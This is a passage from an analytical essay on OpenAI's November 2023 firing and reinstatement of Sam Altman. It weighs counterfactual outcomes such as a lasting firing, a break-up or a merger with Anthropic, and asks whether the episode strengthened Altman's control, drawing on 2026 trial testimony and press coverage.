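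On the Friday of the firing, the directors needed Murati's support with the staff. Toner testified that Murati was instead "strikingly unsupportive" and showed no interest in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Murati had told them that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the firing. Toner said that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", but thought that Murati was the person who could legitimize it.

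By Sunday evening Murati was helping Altman. Field describes the 78 text messages the two exchanged over the next 14 hours. Murati wrote that the directors had explained their reasons to her, that they "don't care if everyone quits", and that they did not want Altman's "hand on agi". She was later the first to sign the staff letter.

Murati has defended this twice. In her deposition she said that the firing had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, transcribed as *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she said that she stood by the feedback she had given the directors, but that she had to act quickly once she saw that their decision might destroy the company. When Chang asked what would have happened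 otherwise, Murati replied, "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded." She added that with hindsight she would have spent more time understanding the transition plan, and that there had not been one.

Murati's answer addresses what would have happened if she had done nothing to bring Altman back once the staff rebelled over the weekend. Toner's complaint is that Murati could have told the staff on Friday afternoon that she had given the directors evidence and agreed with their decision. Murati may well be right about the weekend, but her answer does little to address Toner's complaint.

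It is less clear that Murati ever agreed with the firing. She testified that her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had been asking Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her, which someone could do while still wanting him to stay. By her account, the directors asked for her feedback, made their decision and then asked her to step in. They seem to have assumed that an executive who gave them evidence against Altman would also defend his removal.

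### A rushed process

When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever in his deposition whether the process before the removal had been correct, Sutskever said that "the process was rushed", and that he thought this was because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He had put off proposing Altman's removal until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

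The evidence in Sutskever's 52-page memo was also thinner than its length might suggest. The memo recommended that the directors talk to several colleagues, including Bob McGrew, a senior research executive, but Sutskever did not know whether any director had done so. He had not spoken to most of the people he named either, and said that it "didn't occur" to him. He also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who said she had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but he did not check it with Lightcap.

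This made Murati's support even more important. Publishing the memo on the Friday would have answered the staff's demand for examples, but employees would have asked her whether it was true. Without her support, much of it would have looked like hearsay. Lightcap did not help the directors either. On the Saturday he told employees that the cause was "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

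Sutskever's reason for the haste and secrecy was his belief that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He therefore sent the memo only to the independent directors, by a form of disappearing email. Interviewing half a dozen executives or sounding out a permanent successor could easily have alerted Altman. The directors' majority was also fragile. Sutskever testified that at one point that autumn he had supported asking Toner to leave the board, after she published an article he thought criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic.

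Other preparations would have carried little risk of a leak. The directors could have written an explanation, with two or three checked examples, to publish at noon on Friday. They told Murati about the firing on Thursday, so they could have asked her that evening whether she would defend it, and delayed it if she refused.

Sutskever's criticism of the process deserves some caution because he still held a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he had helped to lead that process, and the other known facts about the weekend support him.

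On the Monday of the crisis, Platformer argued that the board could never have beaten Altman, even with good communication, because he was popular and ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought for the staff. That is probably too strong. The employees who signed the staff letter complained that the directors had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company", so they were willing to work for her, though by then they knew she wanted Altman back. If Murati had defended the firing from the first hour, the directors might have had an even chance of keeping most of the company. Without her the chance was small, perhaps one in ten by Monday.

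A compromise may also have been possible. Fortune (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report that Murati had negotiated to bring Altman and Brockman back "in a different capacity", but the effort failed. If Altman had accepted a lesser post, the firing would technically have held. But a new chief executive probably could not have managed him when most of the staff wanted to work for him.

### Shear's three days in charge

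Emmett Shear, whom the directors appointed on the Sunday night, had run Twitch until earlier that year and was unknown to most of OpenAI's employees. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy". But Shear appealed to people worried about catastrophic risk. In September 2023 he had said that he favoured slowing AI down. If the current speed was 10, he said, a pause would mean 0, and "we should aim for a 1-2 instead". Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a commentary hostile to the board, implied sarcastically that investors and employees would not want to hear this.

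After his appointment, Shear wrote on X that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that", but he did not say what the reasoning was. According to Gizmodo, he then threatened to quit unless the directors told him what was going on. They had most likely given him a general account, but nothing he could check or repeat to the staff. Neither of the chief executives they appointed that weekend was willing to argue the board's case.

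Shear was chief executive for a little over 55 hours. When OpenAI agreed to Altman's return, Shear wrote that he had not been sure of the right path when he arrived, and that this was "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved" (Fortune, 2023). Altman praised Shear's "dedication to AI safety" in OpenAI's announcement.

Supporters of Altman's return can cite this as the verdict of a man who wanted AI development to go much more slowly, and it deserves some weight because Shear had seen the situation from the inside. But he was comparing the options left on Tuesday, when the likely alternative was a mass departure to Microsoft. He did not say that Altman's return was safer than a calm OpenAI under someone else, which was no longer an option. He was also describing a settlement he had helped negotiate, and "doing right by all stakeholders" is a separate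 aim from safety. Gizmodo drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that nobody had listened to Shear's safety concerns and that Altman was now freer than ever to pursue profit.

### Whether safety was the reason

If the directors had fired Altman for moving too fast, his successor would have had clear instructions to slow down, but most of the evidence suggests that this was not their reason. Lightcap told staff that the decision had nothing to do with OpenAI's safety practices. The new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the published summary of its review, quoted in Fortune (2024), the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development.

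Neither source is neutral, since Lightcap was trying to calm frightened staff and the summary came from a board that had just endorsed Altman. But Toner, who had good reason to stress safety if it had been the cause, largely agreed with them. She testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors objected to a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

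Sutskever seems to have cared more about the pace than the others did. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that he and others had disagreed with Altman about how quickly to commercialise the technology (Fortune, 2023). At a staff meeting the day after the firing, he said it had been necessary to make sure that OpenAI built artificial general intelligence for everyone's benefit.

Safety seems to have been involved indirectly in the firing. The directors had a duty to supervise a company that they thought could build something dangerous, and they depended on the chief executive to tell them what was happening inside it. According to Field, they believed Altman had misled them about OpenAI's safety processes, among other things. A more candid successor would have removed that problem, but the directors would still have had to decide what to do with better information. Nothing they said that weekend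 suggests that they had a plan for slowing OpenAI down.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The best evidence on whether a new leader would have reviewed models more strictly is a dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Peters reports that she made sure the model went through the review, to be safe.

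That model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's memo had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", the initials of the safety board, and OpenAI's lawyer called the model Turbo when questioning him about it. His answers add little to Murati's account, because he got the story and the screenshots from her and had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, although at the time he had thought he did. No new facts had changed his view, but he had come to see "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

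Murati is therefore the only first-hand witness. Her account is fairly strong, because she was testifying under oath about conversations she took part in, and it includes a check with a third person. It still leaves open whether Altman lied or misunderstood what Kwon had told him. Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

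By Murati's account, the review took place under Altman only because she doubted what he told her and checked with the lawyer. A review that depends on one sceptical executive will eventually fail. Murati, who had insisted on the review, would have had more authority as chief executive or as Shear's deputy. The directors would also have been less likely to get a false account of what the safety board had approved, like the one Altman gave them over GPT-4.

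A firmer review would have been the clearest safety gain from this outcome, but a modest one. GPT-4 Turbo was an update to an existing model, so skipping the review would have mattered mostly as a precedent for more capable models. The safety board's methods were still crude, and no OpenAI chief executive could have forced Microsoft to wait for approval before testing a model on its own customers.

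### Would OpenAI have slowed down?

AI safety would probably not have been much better served under Murati, who had been responsible for ChatGPT. In an interview she gave as chief technology officer, which Fortune published on the weekend of the firing, she worried about "a race to the bottom on safety" but said competition was good because it pushed progress. In the 2026 interview she called advancing the frontier of AI "incredibly positive" and argued that developers learn what their systems can do by putting them into use. Her 2022 complaints suggest that she would have run fewer projects at once and changed course less often. The company might then have made fewer careless mistakes, but it would have kept releasing models.

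Shear's numbers, taken literally, are far more drastic, since going from 10 to 1 or 2 means cutting the pace by 80 to 90 per cent. But he was talking about AI development as a whole, and he would have controlled only OpenAI. Google and Anthropic both had models roughly as good as GPT-4 by the spring of 2024. If OpenAI had slowed that much in December 2023, the frontier would have stalled for perhaps a few months and then advanced at the pace of OpenAI's competitors.

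Those competitors had shaped OpenAI's decisions even under the old board. Platformer cites reporting in The Atlantic that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 more because it feared Anthropic was about to launch its own chatbot than because it was confident ChatGPT would benefit society. If that is right, the pressure to launch came from the market as well as from Altman, and any successor would have felt it.

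The first pressure on Shear to give up slowing down would have come from the employees. The investors behind the pending share sale expected OpenAI to grow very fast. If they had halved their price because Shear wanted to slow down, an employee with shares worth $10 million would have lost $5 million, while Microsoft was offering to make up the difference. To keep the staff, Shear would probably have had to promise the growth he had taken the job hoping to restrain.

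OpenAI's need for money would have been a longer-lasting problem. A former employee described the company to Platformer as "a money incinerator", and ChatGPT was not close to making a profit. The company later raised $40 billion in the spring of 2025 alone, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. A successor could have accepted less money and trained smaller models, and OpenAI might then have become a respected research institute with little influence over frontier AI. Or the successor could have raised the money anyway, on terms set by investors who had watched the directors fire a chief executive without warning.

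Microsoft would have been the hardest of these investors to refuse. Murati testified that the company had a head start of 6 to 12 months in selling OpenAI's technology, according to Particle News, a news digest. Shear could have delayed the next model, but GPT-4 would have stayed in Microsoft's products. If he had wanted to train a new model, Microsoft could have supplied the computers more slowly or asked for more control in return.

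### A board that had won

Even with these limits, a successful firing would have shown every later chief executive that the board could remove the head of the world's most famous AI company and keep the company running. That knowledge might have made them more candid with the board than any disclosure rule. Murati, who had helped to reverse the firing, argued in 2026 that decisions about AI should not "hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances. The nonprofit board was one such check, and the firing was the only time it used its full power.

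Before making another large investment, Microsoft and other investors would probably have demanded a seat on the board, notice of any dismissal or a limit on the directors' power to dismiss a chief executive. Nadella resolved never to be surprised again after a firing that lasted five days, and he would hardly have been less wary if it had held. The directors could have refused these demands only if OpenAI could do without the money. They would have bargained from a stronger position than the board that agreed to the 2025 recapitalisation, because they would have had an independent majority and a chief executive who owed them the job. They might have kept a larger stake for the charity, or a firmer right to stop a release, but they would have had to give something up.

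## If OpenAI had broken up or merged with Anthropic

In the other two outcomes, OpenAI would have ended as an independent lab, either because its researchers scattered among competitors or because the directors merged what was left with Anthropic. People who would have accepted either result for the sake of safety argue that a charity's directors owe their loyalty to its mission, so they may give up the company if that serves the mission better. Toner relied on the same argument in the remark about the mission that the staff letter quoted.

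### Toner's remark

In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a meeting at which the executive team warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission, and thought she had put it even more directly. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had agreed, he said that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would, but that at the time "the answer was definitely 'No' for me".

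Toner had given her own account in *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a Wall Street Journal interview published the month after the crisis. She said an OpenAI lawyer had told the directors that they would breach their legal duties if the company fell apart, and that they had to resign immediately. She replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission", because she took the warning as an "intimidation tactic". She meant that artificial general intelligence could benefit humanity without OpenAI existing. She added that the directors had worked hard to keep the company going, and had fired Altman to strengthen it.

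The accounts differ on whether Toner was answering the lawyer or the executives, but they agree on what she meant. Charity law gives her some support. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert witness. He told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and exists to pursue its mission, and that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to that mission. OpenAI's lawyer questioned whether Schizer knew enough about AI, but that does little to undermine his description of directors' duties.

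So Toner was right about the directors' duty, but it is much less clear that losing OpenAI that November would have helped the mission. Sutskever's "No" deserves some weight because he had wanted Altman out himself. But he also had a financial interest in OpenAI's survival, with a stake worth about $5 billion by November 2025, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified that on the weekend of the firing he had not been worried about losing his stake.

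Another argument for keeping the company is the value of the charity's stake in it. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked Schizer whether OpenAI lacked money for any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more. If the charity had let the company collapse in 2023, it would have had almost none of this money. But the stake helps safety only if the charity spends it on safety, and its value depends on OpenAI's commercial success, which gives the charity a reason not to slow the business down.

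Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for artificial general intelligence, testified that OpenAI needed vast computing power for commercial products but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", a claim that contradicts OpenAI's founding principles.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI set out those principles in its 2018 charter. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", but that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

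The promise was meant to prevent a late-stage development race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that gave the company the right incentives.

The charter's clause on assisting a rival lab did not apply in November 2023. Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and few people would have given it an even chance of building artificial general intelligence by late 2025. A director who favoured a merger could have appealed only to the broader idea that OpenAI might fulfil its mission by helping someone else. But the charter also committed OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", which would have been hard to reconcile with combining two of the three strongest labs.

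Amodei had seen years earlier that the promise might be hard to keep. He was a senior research leader at OpenAI when it negotiated Microsoft's first investment in 2019. According to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese-language summary of Kevin Roose's September 2026 article in The Atlantic, Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future sale of OpenAI, since a sale was the most likely way to carry out the clause. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. By 2023 Amodei was running Anthropic, which OpenAI's directors wanted to merge with, and Microsoft's approval rights were among the biggest obstacles to a merger.

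Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles, published that April, no longer commit the company to step aside for a safer project. If the board had prevailed in 2023, it would probably have kept the promise, but that was always a weak safeguard if Microsoft could block the most practical way of honouring it.

### Where the researchers would have gone

OpenAI would have broken up among its competitors only if Microsoft had not offered to hire everyone. Nadella's testimony gives some idea of what the staff were planning before that offer. He said the crisis began with "a bunch of people leaving" and moved on to "talking about creating a new company" (Field and Lopatto 2026, live trial coverage for The Verge).

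That company, led by Altman and Brockman, would have attracted the largest group. The venture capital firms that had backed Altman at OpenAI would surely have funded it, but it would have faced the long delay that Patel and Nishball expected for any start-up. Researchers who did not want to wait could have gone to Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, which already had computers.

A rough guess is that a third to a half of those who left would have joined Altman and the rest would have spread across five or six employers. Many of the safety researchers would have chosen Anthropic, as several people who left OpenAI in later years did (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). Sutskever and Murati might have started their own companies sooner than they did.

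The directors would have kept the charity, the ChatGPT brand and the GPT-4 weights. Without researchers, they could have run ChatGPT for a while or handed what they had to another lab. So even a break-up could have ended in a deal with Anthropic, on worse terms than the directors could have got on the Saturday.

### Would the field have slowed down?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its competitors took about a year to match it. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, reported that it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, and opened it to the public in February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and published test results in which it also beat GPT-4. Both companies must have done much of the work on these models before the firing, so a collapse at OpenAI could not have delayed them by much.

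A break-up would therefore have given Google or Anthropic the lead by that spring. After that, it could have slowed progress only by preventing something that only OpenAI would have done. The best candidate is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek released similar models within about four months. They were probably already working on the idea, though o1 showed them that it worked. Without OpenAI, reasoning models might have arrived six months to a year later.

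A break-up would also have spread OpenAI's knowledge. The company had published very little about how it built GPT-4, and several hundred people who knew the details would have taken that knowledge to new employers. Trade secret law would have stopped them from taking code, but not from using their general skill and experience, and California generally does not let employers ban staff from joining competitors. Labs that were well behind in 2023, such as xAI and Meta, would have gained the most.

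Together, these effects of a break-up might have delayed the most advanced models by three to six months and left more companies close to the frontier. For anyone who worries about a race, the delay would not have been worth the added competition, because the delay would have ended within a year and the extra competitors would have remained.

OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped Google, which by November 2023 was already spending heavily to catch up. If anything, the chance to win ChatGPT's users would have given Google another reason to continue. The strongest argument that a collapse would have slowed the race is that OpenAI had made everyone else hurry. A paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023 argued that ChatGPT's launch had created a "sense of urgency inside major tech companies" and led them to rush out products. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative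 AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. But both claims are about how the race began, so they don't show that losing OpenAI would have slowed it in late 2023.

### The talks with Anthropic

A merger would have kept OpenAI's models and some of its people together under Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI partly because he distrusted Altman. The merger talks were short, and the directors who took part disagree about who wanted them.

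Sutskever's testimony is the fullest account of the proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said it came up on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, and that he heard about it from Toner on a call among the directors. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including the co-founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Sutskever recalled that the leaders were excited but raised practical problems.

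He was "very unhappy about it". When the lawyer asked why, he replied, "I just didn't want to." He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. In court in May 2026, he said he had been "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company.

Toner disputed this when the transcript became public. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post saying she had not made the call with Anthropic happen, and that Sutskever was wrong in recalling that the other directors supported a merger. In her deposition, which jurors watched at the trial, she said the board had discussed merging and making Amodei OpenAI's chief executive. She called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto.

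OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic, according to reports from the time. Palazzolo broke the story in The Information on the Monday with *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, citing a person with direct knowledge. The article described the merger as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter who said Amodei had declined both the job and the merger. He turned the job down because of his position at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*. The directors then tried Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI before settling on Shear.

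The 2023 reports are probably right about this. The directors needed a chief executive within hours, and Amodei was the most obvious candidate because he had led the work on GPT-3 and was known for his concern about safety. But he already ran a company, and a merger would have let him take the job without abandoning it. This is also consistent with Sutskever's testimony, in which he admitted he did not know who had started the talks.

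The disagreement about who supported the merger is harder to resolve. When the lawyer pressed him, Sutskever said only that "at the very least, none were unsupportive". Directors who were willing to listen could easily have looked like supporters to someone who hated the idea. Toner's phrase "worth considering" suggests that she was willing to listen, and perhaps no more.

### What stood in the way

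Sutskever said that practical obstacles raised by Anthropic ended the talks, but that he did not know what they were. Marketing AI Institute guesses that they concerned the two companies' agreements with their investors, which is plausible. Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger from OpenAI's side. Amazon had agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google was also a large investor in it. All three sold competing cloud services, and they seem unlikely to have agreed over a weekend on which of them would supply the merged lab's computing.

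Competition law would have delayed a merger by at least a month, because American companies have to notify the authorities of a large merger and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. The staff were threatening to leave within days, so the directors could not wait that long. They could have made Amodei chief executive at once and negotiated the merger later, but he would have had to take over a company in revolt with no certainty that the merger would follow.

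Old quarrels would have made a merger harder. Sutskever's memo on Altman had a section about Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these demands were unfair and blamed Altman for not rejecting them. According to Roose's article, Amodei objected to a 2017 idea of Brockman's and Sutskever's to auction rights to future artificial general intelligence to governments. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had never considered selling the technology to any country. After a merger, Sutskever, the only one of the four directors who fired Altman to lead research at OpenAI, would have had to work for Amodei, with whom he had fallen out.

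The employees would also have had reason to suspect a conflict of interest. Toner had joined OpenAI's board in 2021 in place of Holden Karnofsky, her former manager at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Nothing suggests that this shaped Toner's decisions. But the directors had not explained the firing, and the staff would have noticed that the main beneficiary was a competitor run by Karnofsky's wife and her brother.

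All this makes a merger the least likely outcome, with perhaps a 2 or 3 per cent chance even if the directors had refused to take Altman back.

### One competitor fewer, or the same number

If the merger had somehow gone through with both companies' staff in place, it could have done more for safety than any other version of a successful firing. Google would have been the only other lab of similar strength, and Amodei would have had enough of a lead to be cautious. A lab that is a year ahead can hold back a model for three months of testing and still be in front, while a lab that is level with its competitors loses customers and researchers by waiting.

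With Microsoft's offer open, many OpenAI staff would have left. Amodei knew OpenAI's research far better than Shear did, so some would have listened to him. Others remembered that he had left in 2020 with some of its best researchers. If several hundred people had gone to Microsoft, the field would still have had three leading competitors: Google, Altman's team at Microsoft, and Anthropic with OpenAI's brand and a copy of its models. The merged lab would have been stronger than Anthropic was alone.

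A merger with Anthropic would have reduced competition, but it would also have concentrated power. Campbell testified that her team at OpenAI had worried about a small number of companies controlling too much of the most capable AI. Altman later wrote, as Euronews reported, that artificial general intelligence has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring. This argument is convenient for someone who wants no competitor to get far ahead of him, but it applies to any single leader, so people who distrust Altman should take it seriously too.

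Safety researchers who disagree with OpenAI's management can now leave for Anthropic and continue similar work, which gives OpenAI some reason to listen to them. After a merger, a researcher who lost an argument with Amodei would have had fewer places to go, and outsiders could no longer have used each company's published safety research to judge the other.

### Anthropic's record as a test

The case for a merger assumes that Anthropic's leaders would have developed AI more safely than Altman did. The evidence available in November 2023 was encouraging. Toner's paper praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot to avoid "stoking the flames of AI hype". In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of not training or releasing more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later.

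However, Amodei had done as much as anyone to start the scaling race. In 2017 he argued in an internal paper, *Big Blob of Compute*, that machines become more intelligent mainly as they become larger. That idea pushed OpenAI towards large language models, and his team later built GPT-3. He left because he distrusted the people in charge and disliked how they were commercialising the technology, but he kept building larger models.

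The years since then have not settled the matter, but they have made Amodei's priorities clearer. The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including some that Amodei had publicly opposed, such as mass surveillance. Gazetteer SF's *The high fantasy cult of Anthropic* relayed an Axios report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was close to cutting ties. Amodei risked losing a large customer and angering the government over a limit he thought important. Semafor judged that he had made things worse with an angry leaked memo, for which he apologised, but it thought Anthropic had a good chance in court.

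This shows that Anthropic will accept losses to limit what customers do with its models. It is weak evidence of whether the company would slow down, and its record on that is much less encouraging. Claude 3 Opus helped to end OpenAI's lead and gave customers a reason to expect ever faster releases. Big Technology's *The making of Dario Amodei* reported that annualised revenue grew from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion that July, and that Amodei boasted of running the fastest-growing software company in history at its size. Fortune wrote in November 2026 of an "acrimonious breakup" between Anthropic and the AI safety movement, and some Anthropic researchers have resigned over safety.

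On this record, Amodei would probably have been stricter than Altman about testing models and what customers could do with them, and would have told his directors more. He would not have developed AI much more slowly while Google was close behind. Supporters of the merger can answer that Anthropic's behaviour since 2023 reflects competition with OpenAI, and that a merged lab with a long lead would have been under less pressure. That is a fair point, but the merged lab would have had a long lead only if OpenAI's researchers had stayed. Anthropic also gained customers and recruits by being the careful alternative to OpenAI, and a merger would have removed that incentive to be careful.

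It is also unclear who could have overruled Amodei. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust had the authority to appoint most of the directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In a 2023 merger, OpenAI's charity might have kept the formal power to dismiss him. But Amodei would have been negotiating with directors who had just fired their chief executive without warning and needed him to take the job that weekend. He would have had strong reason to ask for some protection against the same treatment.

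## Whether the failed firing strengthened Altman's control

Many people now think Altman came out of the crisis with more power than he had before it, as Understanding AI predicted on the Monday after the firing. They point out that three of the four directors who voted against him left the board, and that Altman and Microsoft had a say in who replaced them. The new directors then commissioned an inquiry, which cleared the way for Altman to rejoin the board in March 2024. They also argue that everyone at OpenAI had learned that a board that fired him could lose most of its staff within days, so the threat of dismissal was no longer very credible.

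Those events happened, but it is less clear whether Altman ended up with more control than he would have had if the directors had not fired him, and whether the checks OpenAI has acquired since then offset any increase.

### How the new directors got their seats

A fuller version of the text thread about possible directors came out when Nadella testified in May 2026, showing many of the names that he, Scott and Smith discussed with Altman on the Tuesday of the crisis. According to GeekWire, Scott's "strong, strong no" referred to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Scott suggested the games executive Bing Gordon, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's long connection with Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

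Microsoft's executives preferred people who had run ordinary companies, such as Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, and Leslie Kilgore, formerly of Netflix. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the board candidates he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed the "maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". This was a natural view for a large investor, since the old directors had told him almost nothing about their reasons, but it was a poor basis for choosing people whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission.

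GeekWire called Microsoft's role something close to a "shadow veto". Luciano-Adams reported that Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, went further and told reporters that Microsoft was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". The messages support GeekWire's description better than Toberoff's. Altman had asked for Microsoft's opinions, and Nadella testified that the board could have ignored them. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Altman proposed the three initial members. Smith objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and would be deciding Altman's future, but Summers joined anyway.

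Altman made concessions too. He and Brockman returned without their board seats, D'Angelo stayed on the board although he had voted for the dismissal, and Altman accepted an inquiry into the events that led to it. He probably would not have agreed to these terms if he had been in full control of OpenAI that Tuesday. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the board but gave it up in July 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), this removed a possible objection from competition regulators.

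The negotiations had a clearer effect on the board's expertise than on its loyalties. Toner and McCauley had both worked on AI governance, and nobody with a comparable background in AI safety joined until Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in August 2024.

### The March 2024 inquiry

In the text thread, Altman proposed a settlement under which Taylor would handle the investigation into Altman's firing. According to OpenAI, Taylor and Summers then formed the committee that oversaw the investigation and chose WilmerHale. Altman had therefore helped choose the people who would judge the result. This was probably the only arrangement both sides could have accepted that week, but it gave outsiders a good reason to want to see the evidence.

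WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 the board declared its "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board. It also added three directors: Desmond-Hellmann, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Simo later left the board to become a senior executive under Altman.

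WilmerHale's findings, as OpenAI summarised them, were less favourable to Altman than the board's decision suggests. The lawyers attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. They criticised the old directors for acting in haste, without holding a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side, but concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion and that the public statement of 17 November had accurately described their reasons. They found only that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That is a low bar, because a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss.

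The summary does not settle whether Altman misled the directors, and the public still does not know. OpenAI never published the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor told reporters that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust" and that the old board had acted in good faith. If the directors did act in good faith and described their reasons accurately, they believed that Altman had not been candid with them.

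The inquiry was the board's last easy chance to attach conditions to Altman's position. The board could have kept him from rejoining it for another year or two, or published the findings about his candour. Instead it adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These were worthwhile, but none limited Altman in particular.

### Whether the board could dismiss him again

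Before the crisis, Altman liked to say that the board could fire him and that this was important. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *OpenAI #12* that such assurances now mean very little and that Altman effectively controls the company. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" but thought the new directors were pressing OpenAI harder for investor returns. If that is right, Altman could still lose his job for losing too much money, which is a very different check from the one the charity was supposed to provide.

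A second attempt would also lack Sutskever and Murati, who made the first one possible by supplying the evidence against Altman. Both have left. By September 2024 OpenAI had at least 3,500 employees, more than four times as many as at the time of the firing (Meyer and Goldman, 2024, *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention*). Many of the newcomers had come from ordinary technology companies, in jobs such as sales and developer support, and had no history with the charity.

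There is some evidence against the view that the failed firing strengthened Altman's control. When the board expanded in March 2024, Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the new members had no known strong bonds with Altman and had the "gravitas the old board lacked". He thought Altman might not fully control them in another crisis.

Both of his judgements can be true. Directors who have run large companies would probably manage a dismissal far better than the old board did. They would have a successor ready and would talk to Microsoft first, and investors would be more inclined to believe they had a serious reason. But they are much less likely than their predecessors to want to dismiss Altman, because they joined the board after seeing what happened to the last directors who tried, and they have publicly endorsed him.

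### If the directors had left him alone

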